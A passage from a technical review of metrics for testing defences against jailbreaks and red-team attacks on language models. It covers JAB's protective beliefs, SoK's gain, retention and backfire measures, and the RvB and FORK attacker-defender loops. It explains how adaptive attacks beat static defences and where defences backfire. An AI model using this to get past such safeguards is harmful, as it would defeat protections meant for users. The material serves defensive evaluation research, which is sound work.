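| Strong safety | 1.2% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 70.0% |
| Maximum safety | 18.8% | 1.8% | 36.2% | 21.6% |

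The weight greatly changed the wording. On the plain model, toxic prompts almost disappeared, and the success rate fell by nearly 40 percentage points. It also fell on three of the other versions but rose on the one with weak safety. Each figure comes from a single set of seed prompts. In FLIRT's main experiment, success rates for searches that selected prompts by score had standard deviations of up to 13.5 points between seed sets, so some of the smaller changes here may be due to chance.

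The size of the weight is a poor predictor of its effect here either. Each prompt could earn up to 2 points for effectiveness, because two classifiers rated the image, and up to 0.5 for mild wording. Mild wording was worth at most a fifth of the total, yet rewarding it changed most of what the red model wrote on the plain version.

Changing λ in JAB might have a smaller effect. Effectiveness and mild wording can conflict, whereas defended and undefended toxicity may often rise together, much as the success rates did across requests in Xie and colleagues' self-reminder test. If the two toxicities ranked every prompt in the same order, changing λ would not change that order. λ matters more when a defence stops some strong prompts but lets weaker ones through.

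Mehrabi and colleagues report results only for λ₁ = 1, so JAB provides no evidence that this value works better than others. Equal weighting is still a reasonable default, because the same judge scores both outputs on the same scale. It also minimizes the random error of the weighted average when both measurements are equally noisy. With a standard deviation of 0.18 in each condition, that error is 0.13 at λ = 1, compared with 0.14 at λ = 3 and 0.18 at λ = 0. But the weight that minimizes random error may not be the best one for finding the most useful prompts.

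No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a weight between defended and undefended versions of the same target. *AutoRed* (2025) sums unsafe results from several target models, weighting each model equally. *Auto-RT* (2025) comes closer, since it uses feedback from a deliberately weakened copy of the target and finds that the degree of weakening matters.

The researchers could test this directly by running JAB's search several times at each of a few weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, starting from the same sets of seed prompts. Re-ranking the prompts from one finished search would take less compute but wouldn't show how the weight affects the search, because the examples on the list influence what the red model writes next. The researchers would also need a measure other than S to compare the searches, because the scale and meaning of S change with λ. They could generate new outputs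 from the final prompts and report defended and undefended toxicity separately, then test the final beliefs on adversarial prompts that none of the searches had used.

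## Differences, ratios and reversals between the two conditions

A weighted sum ranks individual adversarial prompts. To decide whether a protective prompt is worth using, a developer needs results for a whole set of them, usually the ASR with and without the defence. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) gives formulas for comparing the two rates. It also surveys 272 studies of attacks and defences and adds a large experiment.

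The simplest measure is the defence gain, in percentage points:

defence gain = undefended ASR − defended ASR

Retention is the share of an attack's success rate that survives the defence:

retention = defended ASR / undefended ASR

If 40 of 100 outputs are harmful without the defence and 30 with it, the gain is 10 points and the retention is 75%.

Neither measure shows whether the defence made any outputs worse. For that, Hong and colleagues use backfire, the share of all prompts whose output was harmless without the defence and harmful with it:

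backfire = P(Y₀ = 0 and Y₁ = 1)

Y₀ is the judge's verdict without the defence, Y₁ is the verdict with it, and 1 means harmful.

### Why the prompts have to be matched

Two hypothetical defences each reduce harmful outputs from 40 to 30 in 100. An output is repaired if it changes from harmful to harmless under the defence, and broken if it changes the other way.

| | Harmful in both conditions | Repaired | Broken | Harmless in both conditions |
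|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defence | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Second defence | 15 | 25 | 15 | 45 |

The gain is 10 points for both defences, because the gain equals the repaired share minus the backfire. But the second defence made 15 previously harmless outputs harmful. A developer might adopt the first defence as it is and investigate what went wrong in the second.

A tester can't tell these cases apart using only the two success rates. With rates of 40% and 30%, the backfire rate could be anything from 0% to 30%. The tester has to send the same prompts in both conditions and record each pair of verdicts.

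Matching also changes how strong the evidence is. If a defence had no effect, each changed output would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. All ten of the first defence's changes would then go the same way only about 0.2% of the time, so that defence almost certainly helped. The second defence's changes would split 25 to 15 or more unevenly about 15% of the time, so its gain could easily be due to chance.

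### Ratios at low success rates

A fall from 2 harmful outputs to 1 and a fall from 80 to 40 both give a retention of 50%. With 100 prompts in each test, the defence lowers the rate of harmful outputs by 1 percentage point in the first case and 40 in the second. The first ratio is also much less reliable, because one more harmful output in the defended condition would raise it to 100%, but would raise the second only to 51%. Retention can't be calculated if no attack succeeds without the defence.

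Averaging ratios over several attacks makes this worse. Suppose a defence halves one attack's success rate from 80% to 40% and leaves another's at 2%. The attacks retain 50% and 100% of their success, an average of 75%, although the overall number of harmful outputs has fallen by nearly half. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an average percentage reduction in ASR for each defence, and the undefended rates in one of its tables range from 2% to 74%. If every attack counts equally, a fall from 2% to 1% adds as much to the average as a fall from 74% to 37%.

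The gain has a different weakness, since it can't exceed the undefended rate. Hong and colleagues tested an output filter that cut the average success rate from 26.5% to 2.7% on one group of models and from 37.9% to 2.5% on another, for gains of about 24 and 35 points. Most of that difference comes from the starting rates, since the retention was 10% in the first group and 7% in the second. Reporting both success rates lets a reader calculate either measure.

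### Testing nine defences on 11 models

Hong and colleagues tested 11 target models with 20 attacks and nine defences. Six were hosted models accessed through an interface, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and five were smaller models that the team ran itself. Some attacks and defences need access to a model's internal workings, so the team tested the hosted models with only 16 attacks and five defences. This left 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence, including those with no attack or no defence. The team tried each combination on the same 100 harmful requests, which produced 166,200 outputs.

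Three judges assessed the outputs. The main one was GPT-4.1 mini with a judging prompt, which received only the output. The others were a list of refusal phrases and the HarmBench classifier, which also receives a description of the harmful behaviour. The researchers had no human labels to check the judges against.

The next table gives the main judge's results for five defences on the local models, averaged over the 20 attacks. The repaired share is the sum of the gain and the backfire.

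| Defence | How it works | Gain (points) | Repaired | Backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeGuard | Assesses the risk of a request before answering | 31.0 | 33.4% | 2.4% |
| JailGuard | Compares the responses to altered copies of the prompt | 20.3 | 23.7% | 3.4% |
| SmoothLLM | Makes small random changes to the prompt | 7.2 | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| GradSafe | Looks for signs of an attack inside the model | 1.3 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
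| RPO | Adds an automatically tuned safety prompt | −3.2 | 14.5% | 17.7% |

GradSafe's small gain would suggest that it did almost nothing, but about a fifth of the verdicts changed.

The experiment also includes a case where the ratio is misleading. On the local models, GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters, had an average success rate of 8.2% without a defence and 7.8% with one, a retention of 95.1%. For GPTFUZZER, an automated search for effective prompts, the rates were 84.6% and 47.5%, a retention of 56.1%. Ranking by retention puts GCG above GPTFUZZER, even though GCG rarely worked and GPTFUZZER still succeeded nearly half the time against defended models. Part of GCG's 7.8% comes from RPO, a defence that raised its success rate by at least 14.6 points.

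### A safety prompt with mixed results

Of the nine defences, RPO is the closest to a JAB belief because it is an automatically tuned protective text. According to the main judge, it raised the average attack success rate from 37.9% to 41.2%. It backfired on 17.7% of all outputs, turning them from harmless to harmful. Since about 62% of outputs were harmless without RPO, more than a quarter of those became harmful with it.

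RPO's effect varied widely around its average from attack to attack. It reduced the success rates of GPTFUZZER and one other attack by 36.2 points each, but increased those of four others by 14.6 to 25.5 points. It lowered the success rate by more than one point in only 39% of the combinations of model and attack.

Whether RPO helped on average depends on the judge:

| Judge | RPO's gain (points) | 95% interval |
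|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, output only | −3.2 | −4.3 to −2.1 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.8 | −0.7 to +2.3 |
| List of refusal phrases | +2.0 | +0.7 to +3.5 |

The intervals for the first and third judges exclude zero, in opposite directions. One possible reason is that RPO made models use more refusal phrases without making the rest of the text safer. Without human labels, it isn't clear which judge is most accurate. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of requests, because Hong and colleagues resampled the 100 requests but kept the outputs fixed. When they ran SmoothLLM three times on the same requests, the success rate on one model still varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

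Hong and colleagues ran each attack again on the defended model so, as in JAB's tests with a live red model, the adversarial prompts weren't always the same in both conditions. Their results are matched by harmful request, so some of the measured backfire may come from a better attack rather than from the defence.

To check for this, a tester can look at how the defence affects plain harmful requests, which contain no attack to adapt. Hong and colleagues use the term "clean-input backfire" for harmless outputs to these requests that turn harmful when the defence is added. The rate for RPO was 19.5%, so changes in the attacks can't explain most of its poor result.

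GradSafe's clean-input backfire was 6.6%, which is odd for a method that only flags suspicious prompts. Ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely cause, since a filter based on perplexity (how predictable a text is to the model) had a rate of only 0.2% on the same models. The paper doesn't explain the figure, but the GradSafe software may have sent the requests to the models in a slightly different form.

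Variation between runs can be larger in other set-ups. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Even when the models always chose the most probable token, 5% to 12% of the requests got different labels over five runs. Larsen attributes this to small differences in hardware calculations and to the judge. At the highest randomness setting, the share was 13% to 24%.

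These figures can't be subtracted directly from a backfire rate, because they cover five runs, while a matched test compares two, and they include changes between a refusal and a partial answer. Larsen's results suggest that two runs would differ on very roughly 2% to 6% of requests. If half of those changes went each way, a defence with no effect would show a backfire rate of 1% to 3%. That could account for much of PrimeGuard's 2.4%, but not RPO's 17.7%. Testers can measure the variation in their own set-up by running the undefended condition twice and counting the outputs that change.

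### Plain requests as a baseline

The undefended condition shows what an attack achieves without the protective prompt, but not whether the attack was needed. Some models answer the harmful request when a user simply asks. Hong and colleagues therefore add a clean baseline, in which they send the plain request with neither an attack nor a defence. The ASR lift is the change that the attack makes:

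ASR lift = undefended ASR − clean ASR

Like the defence gain, the lift combines changes in two directions. Induced harmfulness is the share of requests that get a harmless output when sent plainly and a harmful one under attack, and attack suppression is the share for which the reverse is true. The lift equals induced harmfulness minus attack suppression, apart from small differences due to rounding and missing verdicts.

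These are the averages for five of the models over the same 16 attacks, with no defence:

| Model | Clean ASR | ASR under attack | Lift (points) | Induced harmfulness | Attack suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | −30.5 | 8.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | −1.6 | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | +30.0 | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 38.9% | +26.9 | 31.7% | 4.8% |
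| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | +4.7 | 4.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused most of the plain requests, and the attacks more than tripled its rate of harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 41% of the plain requests, and the attacks prevented slightly more harmful answers than they caused. Under attack, the two models gave harmful answers at almost the same rate.

GCG is an extreme case because its added string made harmful outputs less frequent. The five local models gave harmful outputs to 36.0% of the plain requests on average, but to only 8.2% of the requests with the string.

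The clean baseline also helps to compare the hosted and local models. The attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time on the hosted models and 36.8% on the local ones, but induced harmfulness was nearly equal, at 20.4% and 21.2%. Hong and colleagues conclude that the attacks produced new harmful answers at similar rates, which is true as a share of all requests. But the local models had fewer harmless answers for an attack to change, about 64% compared with 90%. Of those answers, the attacks turned about 33% harmful on the local models and 23% on the hosted ones, so the hosted models still look more resistant.

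JAB has no clean baseline because its red model writes complete adversarial prompts, usually with no underlying plain request that a tester could send for comparison.

### Low toxicity from a lack of ability

Hong and colleagues attribute much of Ministral-8B's negative lift to failure to carry out the rewritten requests, rather than to resistance to attacks. Many attacks disguise a request, so a model has to work out the task before it can do it. In one case, Ministral wrote a plan for a fraudulent charity when asked plainly, but returned an empty response to the disguised version. Qwen3-8B identified the hidden word in another request but didn't do the task.

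Some suppressed answers are not failures of this kind. In one of the paper's four examples, the model Phi-4 complied with the plain request but explicitly refused the rewritten one, perhaps because the disguise made the request look more suspicious.

A model's ability can also affect the results in the defended condition. If a protective prompt is long or confusing, a weak model may lose track of the user's request and produce something harmless by accident. The gain would count this as a success, although a more capable model might follow both the protective prompt and the attack. Reading some of the harmless outputs would show whether the model refused, misunderstood or returned nothing.

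Another way to measure how an attack affects a model's ability is to ask it questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines the tax as the share of its usual accuracy that a model loses when a jailbreak gets it to answer. The loss seems to shrink as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy under 28 jailbreaks, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. A low attack success rate on a strong model is therefore more likely to be due to its safeguards, and less likely to be due to confusion, than the same rate on a weak model.

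### The cost in usefulness

A defence that refuses everything would make the product useless but score perfectly on all the measures of defence so far. Its defended ASR, retention and backfire would be zero, and its gain would be as large as the undefended rate allows.

Hong and colleagues therefore also tested the defences on harmless tasks. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two sets of 100 open-ended tasks, from FollowBench and IFEval, which test how well a model follows detailed instructions. The results below are for the hosted models, and the changes are in percentage points.

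| Defence | Gain against attacks | Multiple-choice accuracy | FollowBench | IFEval | Refusals of open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 23.8 | −60.6 | −71.5 | −54.1 | +29.5 |
| Back-translation | 22.0 | −78.5 | −51.9 | −60.0 | +2.6 |
| JailGuard | 10.0 | −18.2 | −30.8 | −12.4 | +26.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 3.8 | −2.8 | −5.9 | −9.7 | +0.4 |

The output filter had the largest gain, but it reduced multiple-choice accuracy from 89.2% to about 29%. According to the paper's appendix, the filter by default replaces any response that doesn't contain a refusal phrase, so it also blocks ordinary helpful answers. Some of these may have got through because the list of refusal phrases includes words as common as "is not". The result is weak evidence about filters that assess what a response means.

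With back-translation, which reconstructs the request from the model's response, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 78.5 points, while refusals of open-ended tasks rose by only 2.6. Counting refusals wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the model still answered, but often not the question the user had asked. A tester of a protective prompt should likewise check both the quality of the answers and the number of refusals.

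Strong protection doesn't always lower test scores this much. On the local models, PrimeGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 37.9% to 6.9%, while multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4.0 points and scores on the two instruction tests fell by 11.7 and 9.9 points. RPO lowered the same three scores by less (1.8, 2.0 and 7.2 points), but it gave no overall protection according to the main judge.

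Other recent papers also report protection and usefulness together. *TERM* (2026) plots how often each defence stops attacks against how often it refuses harmless requests, and includes the undefended model. A defence that refused everything would get the best possible score on the first measure and the worst on the second. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* lists the change in usefulness next to the reduction in ASR. The combination of defences that reduced ASR the most, by 98.2%, also had the largest loss of usefulness, 14.3%. Many developers would prefer another combination that reduced ASR by 97.4% with a 9.2% loss of usefulness.

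### When success rates can be compared

Subtracting or dividing two success rates makes sense only if they measure comparable things. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each measured rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a request drawn from some wider population, under a stated definition of success and stated limits on the attacker. They then set two conditions for comparing rates.

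The first condition, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. In their medical analogy, nobody would compare two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate must accurately estimate its underlying probability. A large sample can't make up for failing either condition.

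A matched test of a protective prompt can meet the first condition fairly easily because the requests, the definition of success and the number of attempts stay the same. The gain then estimates the effect of adding the prompt. If the attack adapts to the defended model, the gain instead estimates how much the defence reduces the success of an attacker who knows it is there. Both estimates are reasonable, but they shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

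The measured gain also depends on which requests are tested. Hong and colleagues started with 300 harmful requests and kept the 50 that models answered most readily and the 50 they answered least readily. This mix suits a test of both attacks and defences, but it doesn't represent the requests a real product receives, so a developer can't use the measured gain to predict how many harmful outputs a defence will prevent.

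Chouldechova and colleagues warn that using the same set-up for every test isn't enough to meet the second condition, since the judge's error rates can still differ. The request shown to the judge also affects its scores. Hong and colleagues gave the HarmBench classifier the same saved outputs from one attack twice, once with the original request and once with the full adversarial prompt, and the success rates differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. In a two-condition test, the judge should therefore get the same description of the request both times, without the protective prompt.

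A comparison can also fail when a tester develops a defence on the test prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a new model whose training data included the benchmark used to evaluate it. The procedure is the same for both models, but the new model's score no longer measures the same ability as the old model's. A protective prompt tuned on a set of adversarial prompts has a similar advantage on that set, so it may reduce toxicity less on new prompts.

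Differences between types of harm are even harder to interpret. Suppose a protective prompt has a gain of 30 points on hate speech and 10 points on fraud. It may work better against hate speech, or the fraud prompts may have been harder to stop. Chouldechova and colleagues say that current practice has no principled way to make prompts equally difficult across categories. A comparison would be fair if both sets of prompts were representative of what users send, but it would then describe how often each harm occurs in use, not which harm the model is inherently more prone to.

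These conditions apply only to claims about rates. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming is meant to find examples rather than measure anything. One harmful output from a defended model proves that the defence can fail, whatever the attack's success rate.

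## Scoring against a defence that keeps changing

A matched comparison needs the same protective prompt throughout, but in JAB's search that prompt can change from one round to the next. The defended half of the score uses b*, the highest-scoring belief on the belief generator's current list. Adversarial prompts from round 5 and round 60 may therefore have been scored against quite different beliefs, yet the red model's list ranks them as if the belief had been the same.

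### Scores that go out of date

In each round, Mehrabi and colleagues' published algorithm for JAB recalculates the scores of the beliefs on the belief generator's list, but it has no matching step for the adversarial prompts on the red model's list. JAB adopts FLIRT's replacement rule, which needs only the stored score of each example, and Mehrabi and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency. Relying on stored scores did no harm in FLIRT, where the target stayed the same for a whole search, but in JAB a stored score can go out of date because the defence changes. The researchers may have rescored the prompts in their code without including the step in the published algorithm.

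In this invented example, the loop tests one prompt early in the search, against a weak belief, and another much later, against a stronger belief. The weight λ₁ is 1.

| | Undefended toxicity | Toxicity with the early belief | Toxicity with the later belief | Stored score | Score with the later belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prompt | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Later prompt | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

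The later prompt causes more toxicity in every condition, but the early prompt has the higher stored score because it was scored against the weaker belief. If the loop had to drop one of the two, it would drop the later prompt. The red model would then keep imitating the early prompt, which the current belief mostly stops. New prompts would also have to score above 1.10 to displace the early one, which gets harder as the beliefs improve.

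Only the defended part of a score can go out of date, because the undefended output doesn't depend on the belief. The early prompt's score is 0.40 too high, and no such error can exceed 1. A larger λ₁ reduces the effect of the error, but it also gives the defence less influence on the ranking.

Outdated scores can also be too low, because a new b* with the best overall score on the belief generator's list may still be worse than its predecessor against a particular prompt. A prompt that failed in round 5 can't return to the red model's list, even if it would succeed against a later belief.

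The same problem affects anyone who tracks the progress of a search, as Mehrabi and colleagues did. If new prompts score lower, the prompts could be weaker or the beliefs could be stronger. Undefended toxicity is easier to interpret over time because the target model doesn't change. If undefended toxicity rises from round to round while defended toxicity falls, the red model is probably writing stronger prompts and the beliefs are improving faster.

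The simplest remedy is to rescore the red model's four examples whenever b* changes. The loop can keep the undefended scores, so this takes only four new outputs each time, or at most about 400 over 100 rounds.

Other systems, which retrain the target model instead of changing a protective prompt, handle old prompts in different ways. In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, Li and Song (2025) send the previous round's prompts to the updated model and keep those that still succeed. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) empty the attacker's store of scored prompts after each update. They do this to stop the attacker from returning to old weaknesses, and it also removes every outdated score. They save the successful prompts separately for later safety training.

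Emptying the list would be drastic in JAB, because the red model has only four examples and would have to start again from its seed prompts. Rescoring the examples instead keeps those that still work.

### How JAB scores its beliefs

Beliefs have the reverse problem, since an old belief may have earned its score against weaker attacks. JAB handles this by recalculating, and Mehrabi and colleagues give two formulas for the score. The more thorough version of JAB, which they call "fully jabbed", uses

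Score(b) = (1/|A|) × Σ (1 − F(G(b ‖ a)))

A contains the four seed prompts and every adversarial prompt the red model has generated so far, and |A| is the number of prompts in A. F and G mean the same as in the red model's score, so a belief's score is 1 minus the average defended toxicity. Including undefended toxicity in the formula would make no difference, because its average over these prompts is the same for every belief.

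The faster, "partially jabbed" version uses

Score(b) = (1/|S|) × Σ (1 − F(G(b ‖ s))) + λ₂ × (1/|N|) × Σ (1 − F(G(b ‖ n)))

S is a fixed set, and Mehrabi and colleagues use the four seed prompts for it. N, which they call D, is a changing set that contains only the newest adversarial prompt.

With λ₂ = 1, the newest prompt has enough weight to change b* often. Suppose belief 1 has an average toxicity of 0.1 on the fixed prompts and a toxicity of 0.7 on the newest one, while belief 2 has 0.3 and 0.2. Their scores are 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, so b* is belief 2. If the next adversarial prompt has a toxicity of 0.1 with belief 1 and 0.4 with belief 2, the scores become 1.8 and 1.3, and b* changes to belief 1. Each change can put the red model's stored scores out of date again.

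The thorough version is steadier because A contains 54 prompts after 50 rounds, so the newest one contributes less than 2% of a belief's score. But this also means that stopping a single dangerous prompt barely raises the score. Cutting the newest prompt's toxicity from 0.8 to 0.1 adds 0.7 to the score in the faster version, but only 0.013 in the thorough version after 50 rounds. If most of the red model's prompts are weak, they can outweigh the few dangerous ones in the score.

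The faster version can also lose protection it had gained. A belief may be the only one on the list that stops a prompt from round 40. By round 41 that prompt no longer counts towards any belief's score, so the loop may replace the belief without any sign that this has reopened a weakness.

The thorough version also costs more. Its 5,450 outputs come from testing the new belief on 4 + t prompts in round t:

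(4 × 100) + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 400 + 5,050 = 5,450

The faster version tests each new belief on five prompts, which takes only 500 outputs.

Rescoring the four beliefs already on the list adds to both totals. If the loop saves its earlier results, each of those beliefs needs one new output per round, for the newest prompt, which adds about 400 outputs over the search. If it regenerates every output, the totals rise to 27,250 and 2,500. The paper doesn't specify which method it uses. Regenerating every output takes a lot of compute, but it stops a belief from keeping its place because of a few lucky results.

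The thorough version makes it easy to keep the adversarial prompts' scores current. It recalculates across every listed belief and every prompt so far, including the red model's four examples, so the loop already has up-to-date defended toxicities for those examples and could refresh their scores without generating more outputs. The faster version would need new outputs, except for seed prompts still on the list.

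### JAB's results from 2023

After 100 rounds, Mehrabi and colleagues placed the highest-scoring belief before every input in two tests. They ran the whole experiment once with GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and once with Falcon Instruct (7 billion), using the same model as target, red model and belief generator each time. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a belief would help a current model.

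The interactive test used a red model with new seed prompts, and the other test used RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were toxic.

| Test | Target model | No belief | BELIEVE | JAB, faster version | JAB, thorough version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | GPT-Neo | 46.2% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Interactive | Falcon Instruct | 15.1% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
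| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-Neo | 3.5% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Falcon Instruct | 3.8% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.7% |

Mehrabi and colleagues describe the reductions as up to 46% in the interactive test and up to 1.5% on the fixed prompts, both in percentage points. Relative to the starting rate, the thorough version removed 99.8% of GPT-Neo's toxic outputs in the interactive test and 43% on RealToxicityPrompts.

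The ranking of the methods in the interactive test is based on few toxic outputs. With 1,000 rounds, the 0.1% on GPT-Neo is one toxic output, compared with about eight for the faster version and 15 for BELIEVE. On Falcon, the two versions of JAB produced about 16 and 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty is also larger than it would be if the outputs were independent, because the red model builds on its earlier prompts.

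RealToxicityPrompts has about 100,000 items, so the random error of each rate is less than 0.1 percentage points. GPT-Neo's toxicity rose from 3.5% to 4.4% with the BELIEVE belief, which is too large a change to be sampling error. The same belief had almost eliminated toxic outputs in the interactive test, so a large effect there doesn't guarantee any benefit elsewhere. GPT-Neo continues the text it gets, and a belief placed before an unfinished sentence may have influenced the continuation in unintended ways.

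The paper reports one result for each method and model. Another search could have ended with a better or worse belief, and using a large set of test prompts doesn't measure that variation. On Falcon, the faster version did better than the thorough one on the fixed prompts, so testing beliefs on more adversarial prompts doesn't always give better results.

The interactive results also suggest that outdated scores may have been a minor problem in JAB. Even without an adversary, BELIEVE reduced GPT-Neo's rate to 1.5%. If JAB's early beliefs were already about that strong, the later ones had little toxicity left to remove, and few stored scores could have been far out of date. The toxicities from the search would settle the question, but Mehrabi and colleagues don't report them.

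### Why the interactive runs are not matched

In the interactive test, the belief affects both the target model's outputs and the prompts the red model writes next. Without a belief, the red model soon collects examples that cause toxic output and can imitate them. With a strong belief, it rarely finds any, so its examples may stay close to the seed prompts.

The 46.1-point difference for GPT-Neo therefore combines two effects. The belief may stop prompts that would otherwise cause toxic output, and it may deprive the red model of the feedback it needs to write strong prompts. Stopping strong prompts protects against any attacker who uses them. Withholding feedback is less reliable, because an attacker could develop prompts on a copy of the model without the belief and use them on the defended product.

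*RAISED* (2026) ran into this problem when testing a defence for AI agents. It used an automated search that learns from successful attacks, but the search received no reward for most combinations of model and defence, so it couldn't tell better attacks from worse ones. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". JAB's red model gets more feedback, because toxicity scores vary even among harmless outputs, but a rate of 0.1% could still mean either that the belief was strong or that the search was weak.

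Mehrabi and colleagues could separate the effects by saving the prompts from both GPT-Neo runs and sending each set in both conditions:

| Prompts from the search against | Sent without the belief | Sent with the belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo without a belief | 46.2% | Not measured |
| GPT-Neo with the belief from the thorough version | Not measured | 0.1% |

If the prompts from the undefended run also caused almost no toxicity with the belief, the 0.1% would be mostly due to the belief itself. If they often caused toxicity, the 0.1% would depend heavily on the red model's lack of feedback. The missing figure in the bottom row would show how dangerous the red model's prompts were when it had to work against the belief. Filling in the table would take 2,000 more outputs from the target model.

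### Replaying old prompts and searching again

Filling in each missing figure in that table requires a replay, in which a tester sends saved prompts to a different version of the defence. In a renewed search, the attacker instead writes new prompts against the version being tested. Researchers usually call the first kind of test static and the second adaptive.

Replaying saved adversarial prompts suits a developer who has just edited a protective prompt. It takes little compute, and because the adversarial prompts stay the same, it shows which outputs improved and which got worse. But the choice of saved prompts can make the new version look too good. Suppose the old and new versions are equally strong, and each lets through a random 20% of a red model's prompts. If the developer saves only the prompts that beat the old version, the old version fails on all of them and the new version fails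 on about 20%. The attack success rate then appears to fall by about 80 percentage points, even though the edit made the protective prompt no stronger.

Saving every prompt from the old search, including the failures, would reduce this bias but might not remove it, because the red model still learned from the old version's weaknesses. A fairer comparison would also run a search against the new version and replay those prompts against the old one.

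*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats fixed attacks as a useful baseline but warns that a capable attacker will adjust to the defence in use. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports one test of an AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest one developed against that model.

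Repeating the search for attacks takes a lot of compute, so tests are often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) limits its adaptive attacks to 40 cases per target model, chosen because the model was vulnerable in them. This helps find failures but probably gives higher attack success rates than an ordinary sample would. With 40 cases, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

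The result of a renewed search also depends on the strength of the attack. A defended rate from such a search means little unless the tester reports the red model, its starting prompts and the number of rounds. If a later version of JAB lowered the toxic rate but used a weaker red model, nobody could tell from that rate whether the beliefs had improved.

### RvB's tests across rounds

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *RvB* on a defence that changed over four rounds. In RvB, short for Red Team versus Blue Team, an attacking system and a defending system take turns. In the experiment on harmful requests, the target was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which the team chose partly because its own safety training was weak. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, served as the guardrail and checked incoming prompts against a list of written rules.

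In each round, the red team tried to get a set of harmful requests past the latest guardrail, with up to 30 attempts per request. The blue team studied the prompts that worked, wrote more general rules and added them to the list. It then tested the new guardrail on harmless prompts to check that the rules weren't too broad.

The guardrail resisted the new attacks on 0% of requests at the start and 45% in the final round, when the red team still succeeded on the other 55%. The average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.50 to 11.09. That average leaves out requests for which every attempt failed, so it understates how much harder the red team's task became.

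To find out whether new rules weakened protection against old attacks, Huang and colleagues defined a measure called cross-round defence efficacy (CRDE):

CRDE(i, j) = (1/|Aⱼ|) × Σ (1 − IsSuccess(p, Guardᵢ))

Aⱼ is the set of prompts that succeeded in round j, and Guardᵢ is the guardrail after round i, where i is at least j. IsSuccess is 1 if prompt p gets past that guardrail and 0 if it doesn't. If 40 prompts succeeded in round 1 and the guardrail from round 3 stops 30 of them, CRDE(3, 1) is 75%.

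CRDE rose with each new guardrail, for old attacks as well as recent ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the guardrail kept its earlier protection as it began to stop new attacks. The conclusion is reasonable, but the test is easy in two ways. Each Aⱼ contains only prompts that beat an earlier guardrail, so if a few of them succeeded by luck, some improvement would appear even without a better guardrail. The blue team also wrote its rules after studying those prompts, so CRDE partly measures how well the guardrail handles its own training examples.

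RvB's design also makes forgetting less likely than in JAB. RvB's blue team adds rules to a list, whereas JAB puts a single belief before the adversarial prompt. JAB can replace that belief with another that lacks its strengths, so a cross-round test would be more informative for JAB. A tester could save b* from rounds 25, 50, 75 and 100 and send all 100 adversarial prompts with each. With the undefended scores already stored, this would take 400 outputs and show directly whether later beliefs had lost any protection.

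Huang and colleagues also tried the first and last guardrails on prompts from four public collections. The last guardrail blocked 99% of the JailbreakBench prompts, up from 96% for the first, and 100% of the AdvBench prompts. The first guardrail had failed on every request when the red team could adapt to it, so its 96% is weak evidence that it would stop a persistent attacker. However, the two tests used different prompts, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to adaptation alone.

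False alarms on harmless prompts stayed low in every round. The cost of the search grew as the guardrail improved, from an estimated $1.00 in the first round to $4.31 in the fourth. A tester who gave every round the same budget might therefore end a search too early and conclude that the defence was stronger than it was.

### Testing against every saved version

CRDE covers only guardrails from the same round as the attacks or a later one. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail, including early guardrails against later attackers. FORK protects AI agents by checking each action before it happens. Its guardrail follows written instructions that the system revises after each round, much as JAB revises its beliefs.

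The attack success rate, averaged over all the saved attackers, fell from 51.0% with the initial guardrail to 36.5% after the first revision and 32.7% after the second. Because every guardrail faced the same attackers, these figures are easier to compare than the scores from successive rounds of JAB. They come from the training tasks, so they show how the search progressed but not how well the guardrails would work on new tasks.

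No saved attacker was the strongest against every guardrail. Because the ranking of attacks depended on the defence, an adversarial prompt's score against a single b* can be misleading.

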